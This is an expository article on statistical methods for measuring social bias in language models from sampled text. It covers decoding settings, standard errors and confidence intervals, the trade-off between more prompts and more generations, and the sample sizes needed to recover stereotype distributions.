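# Measuring bias in language models from sampled text: coverage, decoding settings and the alternative of reading probabilities

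## How bias is measured from sampled text

A language model is a program that assigns a probability to every possible continuation of a given text. Researchers who study bias in these models look for systematic differences in how the output treats social groups, such as more insulting text about one religion than about another, or a different range of jobs for women than for men. A common way to measure these differences is to give a model the beginning of a sentence about each group, have it write multiple continuations, score them, and compare the scores between groups.

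A bias measurement based on sampled text can mislead for two unrelated reasons. The sample may be too small, in which case drawing more text helps. The decoding settings, which are the rules for turning the model's probabilities into text, may also change those probabilities before any text is sampled. More text then gives only a more precise estimate of bias under the changed probabilities. For some questions, a researcher can skip sampling and read the probabilities directly from the model.

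### From logits to text

Language models work on tokens, which are pieces of text: a whole word, part of a word or a single character. A common word such as "nurse" may be one token, while "babysitter" may take two or more. Every model has a fixed vocabulary of tokens, usually tens of thousands of them. Given the text so far, the model computes a raw score, called a logit, for each token in the vocabulary. The softmax function then turns the logits into probabilities. It exponentiates each logit and divides by the sum of all the exponentials:

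p(i) = exp(zᵢ) / Σⱼ exp(zⱼ)

where zᵢ is the logit of token i and the sum runs over the whole vocabulary, token i included. The resulting probabilities add up to 1 and form the next-token distribution.

Suppose a model's vocabulary held only three tokens and, after the prompt "The woman worked as a", the model gave "nurse" a logit of 2, "teacher" 1 and "lawyer" 0 (the numbers are invented). The exponentials of these logits are about 7.39, 2.72 and 1, and dividing each by their sum, 11.11, gives probabilities of about 0.67, 0.24 and 0.09. The same model would compute different logits for "The man worked as a", and a study of occupational bias aims to measure the difference between the two distributions.

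To write text, a program draws one token at random according to these probabilities, adds it to the prompt, and runs the model again on the longer text to get a new distribution. It repeats this until it draws a token that marks the end or the text reaches a length limit. The probability of a whole continuation is therefore a product of conditional probabilities, as Kuchnik, Smith and Amvrosiadis (2022) explain in *Validating Large Language Models with ReLM*, which presents a tool for querying models with text patterns:

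P(x₁, …, xₘ) = P(x₁) × P(x₂ | x₁) × … × P(xₘ | x₁, …, xₘ₋₁)

with every factor also conditional on the prompt. One piece of text sampled in this way is a generation. Running the same prompt again will usually give a different one.

Most programs change the model's next-token distribution before sampling from it. Temperature rescales the logits before the softmax. A value below 1 concentrates probability on the most likely tokens, and a value above 1 spreads it out. Top-k sampling keeps only the k most likely tokens at each step and rescales their probabilities to sum to 1. Nucleus sampling, also called top-p, does the same with the smallest set of most likely tokens whose probabilities together reach a threshold p, so the number of tokens kept varies from step to step. Both are forms of truncation, which sets the probability of unlikely tokens to zero. These rules and the length limit make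 up the decoding settings. A temperature of 1 without truncation leaves the next-token distribution unchanged.

### The pipeline, from prompt to disparity

In *Challenges in Measuring Bias via Open-Ended Language Generation*, Akyürek, Kocyigit and colleagues (2022) describe the usual procedure as a pipeline that starts with a prompt about a group. The prompts "The woman worked as a" and "The man worked as a" differ in a single word, so apart from chance, any difference between their continuations must come from that word. This pair goes back to *The Woman Worked as a Babysitter*, in which Sheng, Chang and colleagues (2019) built ten templates, five about occupations ("XYZ worked as") and five about respect ("XYZ was known for"), and replaced XYZ with phrases such as "The woman", "The man" or "The gay person".

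Other prompts are closer to ordinary writing but less controlled. In *An Analysis of the Effects of Decoding Algorithms on Fairness*, Dhamala, Kumar and colleagues (2022) used both templates like these and sentence openings from Wikipedia articles about men and women. The Wikipedia openings read naturally, but those about men differ from those about women in subject matter as well as gender.

Sentence openings suit a base model, which is trained only to predict text. An instruction-tuned model is further trained to follow instructions, so researchers can give it a task. In *Bias in Language Models*, Lum, Anthis and colleagues (2024) asked for bedtime stories about a child who grows up to have a given occupation, along with short personas and exercises for English learners. They also reversed the direction of the test by naming the occupation in the prompt and looking for the gender that the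 model supplied.

Researchers next run each prompt n times under fixed decoding settings. Twenty runs of each prompt in the example pair would give forty short texts. Researchers then decide how much of each text to score. Sheng and colleagues kept at most one sentence per generation, while Akyürek and colleagues scored the prompt and its completion together, because classifiers often handle sentence fragments badly.

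Scoring needs an automatic tool, and three kinds of classifier score recur in this literature.

*Sentiment* is the emotional tone of a text. Researchers often measure it with VADER, which combines a list of words and their emotional values with rules for context and returns a score from −1 (most negative) to 1 (most positive). Dhamala and colleagues count a text as negative if it scores −0.25 or below.

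*RealToxicityPrompts* (Gehman, Gururangan and colleagues, 2020) measures *toxicity*, or offensiveness, with the Perspective API, a commercial service that defines toxic comments as rude, disrespectful or unreasonable ones that are likely to make people leave a discussion. Its developers calibrated the score, which runs from 0 to 1, to represent the probability that a text is toxic. The study uses 0.5 as the threshold for classifying a text as toxic.

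*Regard* is the esteem that a text shows for the group it mentions. Sheng and colleagues introduced it because a text's sentiment can differ from its regard for the group. In their example "XYZ was a pimp and her friend was happy", the sentiment is positive but the regard for XYZ is negative. In "XYZ, known for his kindness, had died alone", the sentiment is negative but the regard is positive. To build a regard classifier, they had people label generated sentences in which "XYZ" stood in for the group, so that the group's identity could not influence the label.

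None of these tools is neutral. Gehman and colleagues warn that toxicity detectors tend to overrate the toxicity of text that merely mentions a minority identity. This matters for bias benchmarks because their prompts mention such identities by design. If the scored text includes the prompt, a classifier that gives higher scores to text naming a particular group will raise that group's average even when the continuations are identical, and generating more samples will not remove the error.

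Some studies count words instead. Lum and colleagues exclude stories with no gendered pronouns, then classify a story as being about a male if more than half of its gendered pronouns are male, and about a female otherwise. For longer texts, another language model can label the text. In *StereoTales*, Le Jeune, Duchesne and colleagues (2026) used three models to extract the main character's age, religion, income and other attributes from each story, and took the majority answer.

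The researcher averages the scores for each group and measures the disparity as the difference or ratio between the averages. Suppose a classifier finds negative regard in 5 of 20 generations for "The woman worked as a" and in 3 of 20 for "The man worked as a". The rates are 25% and 15%, so the difference is 10 percentage points and the ratio is about 1.67. Rates of 50% and 30% would give the same ratio but twice the difference. Akyürek and colleagues report the ratio of average scores, where 1 means equality. A ratio above 1 means the first group fares worse if the score measures toxicity, and better if it measures positive sentiment or regard. Ratios are also unstable when the average in the denominator is close to zero, as an average on VADER's scale from −1 to 1 can be.

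When a test uses many prompts, researchers must also decide whether opposite disparities may cancel. Lum and colleagues compute, for each occupation, the share of male texts minus the share of female texts. Their "skew" metric averages these differences with their signs, and their "neutrality" metric averages the absolute values. If a model makes 90% of mechanics male and 90% of nurses female, its skew is zero because it favors neither gender overall, but its neutrality score is 0.8 because it heavily stereotypes both jobs.

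### The quantity that the sample estimates

A group average leaves out most of what the generations contain. "Nurse" and "lawyer" may get the same sentiment score, but researchers studying occupational stereotypes would want to know how often each appears. The stereotype distribution, P(a | g), gives the probability that a model attaches each attribute a in a set to a group g named in the prompt. Many different texts can express the same attribute. For example, "nurse at the local hospital" and "nurse for ten years" both describe the woman as a nurse, so P(nurse | woman) is the total probability of all continuations of "The woman worked as a" that describe her as a nurse.

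The size of the distribution depends on the chosen attributes. If these are negative, neutral and positive regard, it has three entries per group. Kuchnik and colleagues define gender bias as a difference between genders in the distribution of professions, and restrict the completions of "The woman was trained in" and "The man was trained in" to ten fields, from art to math. If every occupation a model might write is counted separately, there may be hundreds of entries, many of them rare.

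Le Jeune and colleagues point out that some biases show up only across many outputs, which is a reason to look at the whole distribution. If nearly every secretary in a thousand stories is a woman, the model strongly associates the job with women, even though a reader who judged the stories one by one might object to none of them.

Sampling estimates each probability by counting. If 4 of 20 generations for "The woman worked as a" make her a nurse, the estimate of P(nurse | woman) is 0.2. Estimating a probability or average from random draws in this way is called Monte Carlo estimation. Lum and colleagues point out that, for tests that depend on the next word, word frequencies over many completions converge on the values one could extract from the model directly.

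That equivalence holds only if the sampling program does not change the model's probabilities. "The stereotype distribution" can therefore mean either the model's own distribution, which follows from the unmodified softmax probabilities, or the distribution of the text that users receive after temperature, truncation and the length limit are applied. A product may also add hidden instructions to the prompt or filter the replies, which moves the second distribution further from the first.

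Whether a study should measure the model's own distribution or the one produced by particular decoding settings depends on its purpose. The model's own distribution is the natural target for a study of the associations a model learned in training. An audit of a writing assistant should use the assistant's actual settings, because users never see associations that truncation removes. Results are misleading when a study measures one distribution and presents it as the other. Su, Lou and colleagues (2026) distinguish the two in *SPAGBias*, a study of gender associations with urban spaces such as kitchens and garages. They sampled answers about whether men or women are more likely to be found in each space, and separately read the log-probabilities of the gender words, which the temperature setting does not affect.

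Researchers do not always control the decoding settings. *A Crowd-Audited Atlas of Implicit Bias in LLM-Powered Agents* (2026) studied simulated decisions by OpenAI's GPT-5.4. The study's code contained temperature values, but they had no effect, and the model ran at a temperature of 1.0 throughout.

### How many generations studies draw

Published sample sizes range from one generation per prompt to thousands per group. The table below adds two studies to those already described. *Societal Biases in Language Generation* (Sheng, Chang and colleagues, 2021) surveys the field and runs its own comparison of decoding methods. *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* (2026) applies the sampling design to code that models write. *RealToxicityPrompts* compares models rather than social groups, but it samples and scores text in the same way.

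| Study | Year | Generations | Decoding settings stated |
|---|---|---|---|
| Gehman and colleagues | 2020 | 25 per prompt | nucleus, p = 0.9; up to 20 tokens |
| Sheng and colleagues | 2021 | 1,000 per group, for regard | top-k with k = 40 and temperature 0.7; or nucleus with p = 0.95 |
| Akyürek and colleagues | 2022 | 20 per prompt; 5 for GPT-3 | software defaults unless varied; for GPT-3, temperature 0.6 or 1.0 and 10 or 30 tokens |
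| Dhamala and colleagues | 2022 | 100 per prompt at each setting | p from 0.1 to 0.9; k from 10 to 2,000; temperature from 0.4 to 0.9 |
| Kuchnik and colleagues | 2022 | 5,000 per gender | no top-k, top-p or temperature scaling |
| Lum and colleagues | 2024 | 30 (Llama 2) or 64 (PaLM) per task and occupation | at most 1,000, 150 or 100 tokens, depending on the task |
| Su and colleagues | 2026 | 30 per urban space | temperature 1 |
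| Le Jeune and colleagues | 2026 | 1 per prompt; 36 per attribute value and language | temperature 1; at most 8,192 tokens |
| *Social Bias in LLM-Generated Code* | 2026 | 5 per task | temperature 1.0; repeated at 0.2, 0.4, 0.6 and 0.8 |

The settings column is uneven because papers report their decoding settings unevenly. Dhamala and colleagues observed in 2022 that fairness evaluations mostly used a software library's defaults or named a decoding method with little discussion, and that some left out the details. Temperature alone does not fully specify the decoding settings, since a program can run at temperature 1 and still truncate the distribution it samples from.

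Readers also can't rank the studies by the numbers in the third column, because those numbers count different things. Lum and colleagues collect 30 generations per occupation, which makes 1,200 per task when they average over 40 occupations. Five programs for each of 343 coding tasks make 1,715 per model. The relevant sample size is the number of generations used to compute the reported figure, which is 30 for a single occupation and 1,200 for the average over all 40. Pooling also changes what the figure measures. Le Jeune and colleagues collect 36 stories for each attribute value, each from a different scenario, such as a job interview, a family dinner or an arrest. Their pooled rate is an average over these scenarios, with only one story from each.

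## The error in a bias rate estimated from a fixed number of generations

Suppose a classifier finds negative regard in 3 of 25 generations for one prompt. Another 25 generations with the same prompt and decoding settings would probably give a different count. The standard error measures how far a rate estimated from 25 generations typically falls from p, the probability that the model produces a negative text.

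### The standard error of one rate

Each generation adds 1 to the count with probability p and 0 otherwise, so a single draw has variance p(1 − p). The program starts every generation from the same prompt with fresh random numbers, which makes the draws independent, and the average of n independent draws has variance p(1 − p)/n. The standard error is the square root of this:

SE = √(p(1 − p) / n)

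If a model writes negative text 10% of the time, the standard error of the rate estimated from 25 generations is √(0.10 × 0.90/25) = 0.06, or 6 percentage points. The estimate will usually fall between 4% and 16%, and about one sample in fourteen will contain no negative text. The standard error shrinks with the square root of the number of generations, so halving it takes four times as many.

The formula applies to yes-or-no labels. For an average of graded scores, such as toxicity between 0 and 1, *Adding Error Bars to Evals* (Miller, 2024) replaces p(1 − p) with the variance of the observed scores. Applying the yes-or-no formula to graded scores tends to make the error bars too wide.

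When the two samples are independent, the standard error of a disparity is √(SE₁² + SE₂²), which is larger than the standard error of either rate. In the earlier example, with 5 negative texts out of 20 for women and 3 out of 20 for men, the 10-point difference has a standard error of 12.5 points. A 95% interval, which extends 1.96 standard errors to each side, runs from about −15 to +35 points, so a researcher can't tell from this sample which group the model produces negative texts about more often.

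Before drawing any text, a researcher can work out how many generations a comparison needs. The calculation requires a significance level (the accepted chance of a false alarm, usually 5%) and a power (the chance of detecting a real difference, usually 80%). For one prompt per group, Miller's sample-size formula reduces to

n = (1.96 + 0.84)² × [p₁(1 − p₁) + p₂(1 − p₂)] / (p₁ − p₂)²

where 1.96 and 0.84 are the values of the normal distribution that correspond to 5% and 80%. Telling a rate of 10% from one of 15% takes 7.85 × (0.09 + 0.1275) / 0.0025, or about 680 generations per group. Telling 10% from 12.5% takes about 2,500.

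The table below applies the formula in reverse, starting from sample sizes in the range that published studies use. The last column gives the smallest increase over a 10% rate that a study has an 80% chance of detecting. The entry for 25 generations is rough, because the normal approximation is poor at that size.

| Generations per group | Standard error of a 10% rate | Smallest increase detected with 80% power |
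|---|---|---|
| 25 | 6.0 points | about 32 points |
| 100 | 3.0 points | about 15 points |
| 1,000 | 0.9 points | about 4 points |
| 5,000 | 0.4 points | about 2 points |

Small samples also exaggerate the differences they detect. With 25 generations per group, the smallest difference that is significant under the standard test is 16 points (4 negative texts in one group and none in the other). If the true difference is 5 points, every significant result overstates it at least threefold.

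Metrics built on absolute values, such as the "neutrality" metric of Lum and colleagues, can be above 0 even when a model has no bias. Suppose a model has no gender association and writes 30 gendered stories per occupation. By chance, few occupations will split exactly 15 to 15, and the neutrality score will be about 0.14. Generating more stories per occupation lowers this figure, but adding more occupations doesn't, because absolute values are never negative and so can't cancel out.

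### Intervals for small samples

The interval of 1.96 standard errors on each side relies on the central limit theorem (CLT), by which the average of many independent draws is roughly normally distributed. *Don't Use the CLT in LLM Evals* (Bowyer, Aitchison and Ivanova, 2025) examines what happens when there are few draws. The paper is about tests of ability, but its simplest case, a series of independent yes-or-no outcomes, also applies to counting negative generations.

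If none of the 25 generations is negative, the observed rate and its estimated standard error are both 0, so the confidence interval has no width. The researcher would report with complete certainty that the model never writes negative text about the group. If the observed rate is above 0% but below about 13%, as many bias rates are, the interval includes impossible values below 0%.

The intervals also miss the true rate too often in general. Bowyer and colleagues drew 100 true rates evenly between 0 and 1, simulated 200 datasets of 3, 10, 30 and 100 outcomes for each, and counted how often the interval contained the true rate. The 95% intervals contained it only 92.5% of the time at 100 outcomes, and less often with smaller samples. Intervals from the bootstrap, which resamples the observed data thousands of times and measures how much the average varies, also contained the true rate too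 rarely. If all 25 texts in a sample are harmless, every resample will be harmless too, so the bootstrap can't measure the error.

Bowyer and colleagues recommend either of two replacements. The Wilson score interval contains every value of p for which the observed rate would lie within 1.96 standard errors, with the standard error computed from that value of p and not from the observed rate. It therefore keeps a sensible width when the count is zero. The alternative is a Bayesian interval. It starts from the assumption that all rates between 0 and 1 are equally likely. After S negative texts in n generations, the updated distribution for p is Beta(1 + S, 1 + n − S), and the interval runs from its 2.5th to its 97.5th percentile. To the nearest point, the two methods agree in these examples:

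| Negative texts out of 25 | Normal-theory interval | Wilson or Bayesian interval |
|---|---|---|
| 0 | 0% to 0% | 0% to 13% |
| 2 | −3% to 19% | 2% to 25% |
| 5 | 4% to 36% | 9% to 39% |

A third method, the Clopper–Pearson interval, guarantees at least the stated coverage but is usually wider than necessary. *How I Met Your Bias* (Roos, Iakovleva and colleagues, 2026) uses it for image generators, treating the share of generated lawyers who appear male as a binomial proportion. Each share is based on 650 to 7,178 images, far more than the 20 to 30 texts behind many rates published for language models.

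For the difference between two groups, Bowyer and colleagues recommend drawing a few thousand values from each group's Beta distribution, subtracting them in pairs, and taking percentiles of the differences. In the example of 5 and 3 negative texts out of 20, this gives an interval of about −15 to +33 points, close to the normal-theory one. The draws also give a 77% probability that the model's true rate is higher for women, which normal theory does not provide. They can also be used to calculate an interval for the ratio of the two rates. The observed ratio is 1.67, but the data are compatible with ratios from about 0.5 to more than 5.

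Bowyer and colleagues found that the Bayesian interval's coverage generally stayed at or above that of normal-theory intervals, even when its starting assumption didn't match the true rates. Their tests included true rates clustered near one end, which matters here because a rate of negative text may be more likely to be low than high. They decline to name a sample size above which normal theory becomes safe, since the Wilson and Bayesian intervals are as easy to compute and no worse in large samples. Miller recommends normal-theory errors for tests with large numbers of questions, where the two papers agree. Any of these intervals can be used for an average over 1,200 generations, but a rate for a single occupation with 30 generations needs a Wilson or Bayesian interval.

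### How well a few draws recover token probabilities

Where a model's true probabilities are available, researchers can compare them with estimates from repeated sampling. Kuditipudi, Huang and colleagues (2025) made this comparison in *Blackbox Model Provenance via Palimpsestic Membership Inference*, while developing a test of whether one model derives from another. The test needs token probabilities, but some services return only text, so the researchers tried estimating the probabilities by sampling. They gave OLMo-7B, an open model, the first 16 tokens of each of 3 million passages from its training data. For each passage, they sampled the next token up to 16 times and recorded how often it matched the next token in the passage.

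They then ranked the passages by estimated probability and by true probability, and computed the Spearman correlation between the two rankings, which is 1 when the orders are identical. The correlation was 0.71 with one sample per passage, 0.85 with four and 0.92 with sixteen.

These correlations do not show that sixteen samples are enough to measure bias. A ranking of millions of varied passages includes tokens that are almost certain and tokens that are almost impossible, and a few draws can separate those. A bias study may have to distinguish a probability of 10% under one prompt from 15% under another. With sixteen draws, the standard error of a 10% probability is 7.5 points, which is larger than the 5-point difference. Kuditipudi and colleagues say that their test requires an accurate ranking, not accurate probabilities.

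Their test nevertheless gave a clear result with a single draw per passage (p = 0.00016), even though each estimate could only be 0 or 1, because the errors averaged out over 3 million passages. A bias study can do the same if it aims to estimate an average over prompts rather than a rate for any single prompt.

### More generations or more prompts

A benchmark average has two sources of random error. The model may write different texts for the same prompt, and the researcher could have chosen different prompts. Miller separates the two by treating the questions in a test as a random sample from a much larger population of possible questions. Applied to a bias benchmark with n prompts and K generations for each, his formula is

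Var(average) = (Var(x) + E[σ²]/K) / n

Here x is the true rate of negative text for a prompt, and Var(x) measures how much this rate differs from prompt to prompt. The variance of a single generation's score for a given prompt is σ², which equals x(1 − x) for yes-or-no labels, and E[σ²] is its average over prompts. More generations per prompt shrink only the term with E[σ²], while more prompts shrink both terms.

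In Miller's worked example, the true rates are spread evenly between 0 and 1. Then Var(x) is 1/12 and E[σ²] is 1/6, so generation noise makes up two thirds of the variance when K = 1. Using two generations per prompt instead of one cuts the total variance by a third, using four cuts it by half, and using six cuts it by five ninths. No number of generations can cut it by more than two thirds, because the remaining third comes from the choice of prompts. Miller advises raising K until E[σ²]/K is much smaller than Var(x). He warns against lowering the temperature to reduce generation noise, since that changes the quantity under study. Reading next-token probabilities, where a test allows it, removes the noise without changing that quantity.

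The proportions look different when rates are low. Suppose half of a benchmark's possible prompts lead to negative text 5% of the time and the other half 15% of the time. The average is 10%, Var(x) is 0.0025 and E[σ²] is 0.0875, so generation noise accounts for 97% of the variance at K = 1. Repeated generations are then much more valuable than in Miller's case. Spreading them over more prompts is still better. With 1,000 generations to spend, the options are:

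| Prompts | Generations per prompt | Standard error of the average |
|---|---|---|
| 1,000 | 1 | 0.95 points |
| 100 | 10 | 1.06 points |
| 10 | 100 | 1.84 points |

This ordering holds in general. For a fixed total of nK generations, the variance is (K × Var(x) + E[σ²]) / (nK), which is lowest when K = 1. If writing more prompts takes no extra effort, a researcher who wants only an overall average should generate only once from each prompt.

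### Why generations from one prompt do not count separately

A researcher who used 10 prompts and 100 generations each might pool all 1,000 labels and apply the formula for a single rate, which would give a standard error of 0.95 points, about half the correct figure. The formula assumes independent observations of the benchmark, but generations from the same prompt are independent only as draws from that prompt's distribution. If one prompt tends to elicit insults, all 100 of its generations are more likely to contain them, and generating more text from it adds little information about the other prompts.

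Survey statisticians express the loss as a design effect, 1 + (m − 1)ρ, where m is the number of observations per cluster and ρ is the correlation between observations in the same cluster. In the example, ρ is 0.0025/0.09, or about 0.028. Even with a correlation this small, the design effect is 3.75 when m = 100, so the 1,000 generations carry as much information as about 267 independent ones.

One common remedy, which Miller recommends, is to average the generations for each prompt and compute the standard error across the n prompt averages. Another, for prompts that come in families, such as several rewordings of one template, is to use clustered standard errors, which add a term for the correlation within each family. On three tests of reading and mathematics, Miller found that clustered standard errors were 1.1, 1.9 and 3.05 times as large as those that ignored this correlation.

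Qiu (2026), in *How Many Sources, Not Just How Many Problems*, measured the effect of drawing problems from fewer templates on GSM-Symbolic, a set of mathematics problems with many versions of each template. When 100 problems came from 100 different templates, the score's standard deviation across repeated samples was 2.65 points. When they came from 10 templates with 10 versions each, it was 9.24 points. The naive 95% interval had almost the same width in both cases, but with 10 templates it contained the true score only 51% of the time. The templates explained about three quarters of the variance in success rates. On SWE-bench Verified, a set of programming tasks from 12 code repositories, the repository typically explained only about 3% of the variance, and concentrating the tasks in fewer repositories did much less harm.

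Both tests measure ability, so their values of ρ do not carry over to bias, but the same arithmetic applies. It matters for benchmarks such as that of Sheng and colleagues, whose ten templates make at most ten clusters. With so few clusters, even the corrections become unreliable. When Qiu resampled whole templates from a set of ten, the intervals covered the true score 85% of the time. Bowyer and colleagues found that clustered normal-theory intervals fell short of their stated coverage in small simulated datasets, and only a Bayesian model with a separate success rate for each cluster reached it. To correct the shortfall, Qiu estimated ρ from other templates in a pilot study and multiplied the width of the naive interval by the square root of the design effect. This restored coverage to between 93% and 98% for the average success rate.

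Significance tests also need to account for generations that are not independent. *To Compare, or Not to Compare* (2026), a study of methods for evaluating social bias, used 1,350 generations for each evaluation prompt, 25 for each of 54 variations. Its randomization test swapped results at random to estimate how large a difference could arise by chance. The test moved all 1,350 generations as a single block. Swapping them one at a time would have treated them as 1,350 independent pieces of evidence.

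The variance between prompts matters only if the researcher wants to generalize beyond the prompts in the test. If the claim is only about how a model completes ten particular templates, the templates are fixed, so Var(x) drops out and generation noise is the only random error. A claim that the model is biased against a group does generalize, because the templates are a small sample of the ways people might mention that group.

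### Which kind of noise is larger

Most bias benchmarks put both groups into the same templates, which allows a paired comparison in which the researcher computes the disparity within each template and then averages. If a template about prison raises the rate of negative text equally for both groups, the disparity doesn't change. Miller shows that pairing lowers the variance of a difference by 2Cov(x_A, x_B)/n, where the covariance measures how closely the two sets of true rates move together. He derived this for two models answering the same questions, but the algebra is identical for two groups in the same templates. The remaining prompt noise is the variation in the disparity between templates.

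*Measuring all the noises of LLM Evals* (Wang, 2025) estimates both kinds of noise for every pair of models on a range of tests. It uses "prediction noise" for the variation between answers to the same question and "data noise" for the variation from the choice of questions. In paired comparisons, prediction noise was usually larger. On MATH500, a set of 500 mathematics problems with about 1,000 answers per problem from each model, its standard error was about twice that of data noise. For two training runs from the same checkpoint, compared on SWE-bench Verified, it was about six times as large. Averaging 36 answers per question in that case would cut the total standard error to about a quarter.

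The likely reason is that the same questions tend to be hard for different language models, so pairing removes most of the data noise but none of the prediction noise. Which kind of noise is larger also depends on decoding settings. On CRUXEval, a test of reasoning about code, prediction noise was larger than data noise at a temperature of 0.8 but smaller at 0.2, while the total stayed about the same.

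If bias benchmarks behave in the same way, a researcher with a fixed set of templates should generate many texts from each. However, Wang points out that all the data come from tests with correct answers, and the result may not transfer to bias benchmarks. A hard mathematics problem is hard for most models, but a stereotype links a particular group to a particular subject. A template about crime may therefore increase the amount of negative text for one group and not for the other, and pairing can't remove that variation.

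In *BiAxisBias*, Gan, Dong and Li (2026) compared rewording bias questions with repeating them. They placed each of 200 stereotype statements, 20 for each of ten categories such as religion, age and disability, in 401 templates. The templates varied the task, the role given to the model, the perspective, the sentiment and the wording. Eight models, including GPT-5.4, Claude Sonnet 4.6 and LLaMA-3 70B, gave 641,600 responses in total. Most templates asked for a definite choice, such as one of two options, so the study measures endorsement of stereotypes, not the content of free text.

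In one experiment, researchers asked models whether they agreed with a statement, using five wordings that meant the same thing. The answer changed at least once in 17.1% of 1,600 combinations of model and statement. Some of these changes would have occurred without any rewording, so the researchers also ran the same prompt three times for 320 of the combinations and compared the results with sets of three wordings. The answer changed in 10.5% of cases with three wordings and in 6.3% with three identical prompts, a difference of 4.25 percentage points (95% interval 0.97 to 7.47).

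Rewording therefore produces more variation than repetition does, but this result does not contradict Wang's. The models ran at temperature zero, which is meant to make them choose the most likely token every time and so suppresses most generation noise. At a temperature of 1, identical calls would probably give different answers more often, and the comparison might come out differently. The interval also includes a difference of only one point.

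A second experiment in *BiAxisBias* tested more directly how to allocate a fixed number of responses. Each model's reference score was its average over 360 templates and all 200 statements. The experiment simulated 10,000 audits of 200 responses per model, drawn from the stored answers. Audits that put all 200 statements into one template missed the reference by 10.63 points on average. Audits that drew 200 combinations of template and statement at random missed it by 1.86 points, and those that deliberately covered all 18 types of template missed it by 1.75. Single-template audits also put 20.6% of model pairs in the wrong order, compared with 4.8% for random audits.

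If 200 responses were independent draws from the whole set, the average error could not exceed about 2.8 points, whatever the true rate. Most of the 10.63 points must therefore come from the choice of template. This figure overstates the effect of wording alone, because templates also differ in the task or role they assign, such as answering as a military expert. Across the five equivalent wordings, the gap between a model's lowest and highest scores was 5 to 14 points. Even a 5-point gap is as large as the difference between rates of 10% and 15%, which takes 680 generations per group to detect.

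### Dividing a budget

A pilot study can show which source of error dominates in a given benchmark. The researcher runs a few dozen prompts with perhaps ten generations each and estimates both variances. The observed prompt averages differ more than the true rates do, because each average contains generation noise of its own. Wang therefore subtracts that noise. For yes-or-no labels, with p̂ as the observed rate for a prompt, the estimate becomes

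Var(x) ≈ (variance of the prompt averages) − (average of p̂(1 − p̂)) / (K − 1)

In the example with true rates of 5% and 15% and ten generations per prompt, the prompt averages would have a variance of about 0.01125, and the correction would subtract 0.00875, leaving 0.0025. Without the correction, the researcher would overestimate the variance between prompts more than fourfold and spend too much on writing new prompts.

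The best split between prompts and generations then depends on what a prompt costs. If writing and checking a prompt costs as much as c generations, the error for a given budget is smallest when the number of generations per prompt is K = √(c × E[σ²] / Var(x)), with a minimum of one. In the example, the ratio of the variances is 35, so if a prompt costs as much as 50 generations, the researcher should draw about 42 texts from each. If a program fills in templates automatically and a new prompt costs no more than one generation, about six are enough. For a paired comparison of two groups, the same calculation applies to the disparity within each template, and K is the number of generations for each group.

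## How many generations it takes to recover a whole stereotype distribution

A rate of negative text is one number, while a stereotype distribution has a probability for every attribute. If a researcher sorts continuations of "The woman worked as a" into 40 occupations and estimates each probability from 25 generations, at least 15 of the estimates will be zero, whatever the model's true probabilities are.

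### The error of a whole distribution

Statisticians usually measure the error of an estimated distribution by its total variation distance from the true one, which is half the sum of the absolute differences:

TV(P, Q) = ½ Σₐ |P(a) − Q(a)|

Suppose a model's true probabilities are 0.5 for nurse, 0.3 for teacher and 0.2 for lawyer, and a sample gives 0.6, 0.3 and 0.1. The distance is ½ × (0.1 + 0 + 0.1) = 0.1, because the sample moves 0.1 of the probability from lawyer to nurse. The distance is 0 for identical distributions and 1 for distributions with no attribute in common. It also equals the largest error in the total probability of any set of attributes. If the distance is 0.1, the estimated share of women in jobs that need a degree is off by at most 10 percentage points.

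Canonne (2020), in *A short note on learning discrete distributions*, derives a limit on the average distance between a sample and the true distribution. The average absolute error of one estimated probability is at most its standard error, √(P(a)(1 − P(a))/n). Adding these up over all attributes and halving the sum gives

E[TV] ≤ (1 / (2√n)) × Σₐ √(P(a)(1 − P(a)))

By the Cauchy–Schwarz inequality, the sum on the right is at most √(K − 1), where K is the number of attributes. It reaches this value when all K attributes are equally likely. Therefore

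E[TV] ≤ ½ √((K − 1) / n)

(Canonne drops the factor 1 − P(a) and so gets K in place of K − 1.) For 40 occupations and 25 generations, the average error is at most ½ × √(39/25), or about 0.62. Guaranteeing an average error of at most 0.05 takes 39 / (4 × 0.05²) = 3,900 generations for each group.

Recovering a distribution over fewer attributes takes far fewer generations. Kuchnik and colleagues drew 5,000 generations per gender and sorted them into ten fields of study, so their average error is at most about 0.02. With 25 generations, merging the 40 occupations into five sectors would lower the limit on average error from 0.62 to 0.20, but the results would no longer distinguish nurses from surgeons.

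An average error of 0.05 still allows larger errors in some samples. Canonne points out that replacing one of the n generations changes the error by at most 1/n, which keeps the error close to its average. By the same reasoning, about 7,600 generations are enough to keep the error below 0.05 in at least 95% of samples.

### Why a concentrated distribution needs fewer

The figure of 3,900 is enough for every possible distribution over 40 occupations, and it is somewhat cautious even for the least favorable one, in which all 40 are equally likely. In that case, when the sample is large, the average absolute error of each estimate is about 0.8 standard errors, so roughly 2,500 generations are enough. A better estimation method cannot remove the dependence on K. *On Learning Distributions from their Samples* (Kamath, Orlitsky and colleagues, 2015) derived tight bounds on how well any method can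 do in the worst case.

Real stereotype distributions are often far from even. Suppose that five occupations have a probability of 18% each and the other 35 share the remaining 10%. The sum in Canonne's intermediate formula is then about 3.8, compared with 6.2 for an even distribution, so about 1,440 generations are enough to guarantee an average error of at most 0.05. A researcher doesn't know the true probabilities in advance, but a pilot sample can show whether a few occupations dominate.

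Raw frequencies are not always the best estimate of the distribution. They give zero probability to anything the sample missed, and therefore too much total probability to what it contained. In *Instance Optimal Learning of Discrete Distributions*, Valiant and Valiant show that "de-noising" the frequencies can often give a significantly more accurate estimate without assuming anything about the distribution's shape.

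### Attributes that the sample misses

An attribute with probability p is missing from all n generations with probability (1 − p)ⁿ. An occupation that the model names 1% of the time therefore has a 78% chance (0.99²⁵) of not appearing in 25 generations. A researcher needs 299 generations to have a 95% chance of seeing it at least once, and 2,995 if the occupation's probability is 0.1%.

These gaps can look like bias. Suppose a model gives an occupation 1% of the time for women and 1% of the time for men, and a researcher draws 25 generations per gender. The occupation has a 35% chance of appearing for only one gender. A list of jobs that a model "only gives to women" may therefore consist largely of rare jobs that happened to turn up in only one of the two samples.

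Coverage is the share of the model's output probability that belongs to attributes seen at least once. The expected share that remains unseen is

E[unseen] = Σₐ P(a) × (1 − P(a))ⁿ

Each attribute contributes its probability times the chance that the sample misses it. The table compares 40 equally likely occupations with the uneven distribution described above, in which five occupations have 90% of the probability.

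| Generations | Even: average error at most | Even: average coverage | Uneven: average error at most | Uneven: average coverage |
|---|---|---|---|---|
| 25 | 0.62 | 47% | 0.38 | 90% |
| 100 | 0.31 | 92% | 0.19 | 92% |
| 1,000 | 0.10 | over 99.9% | 0.06 | 99.4% |
| 3,900 | 0.05 | over 99.9% | 0.03 | over 99.9% |

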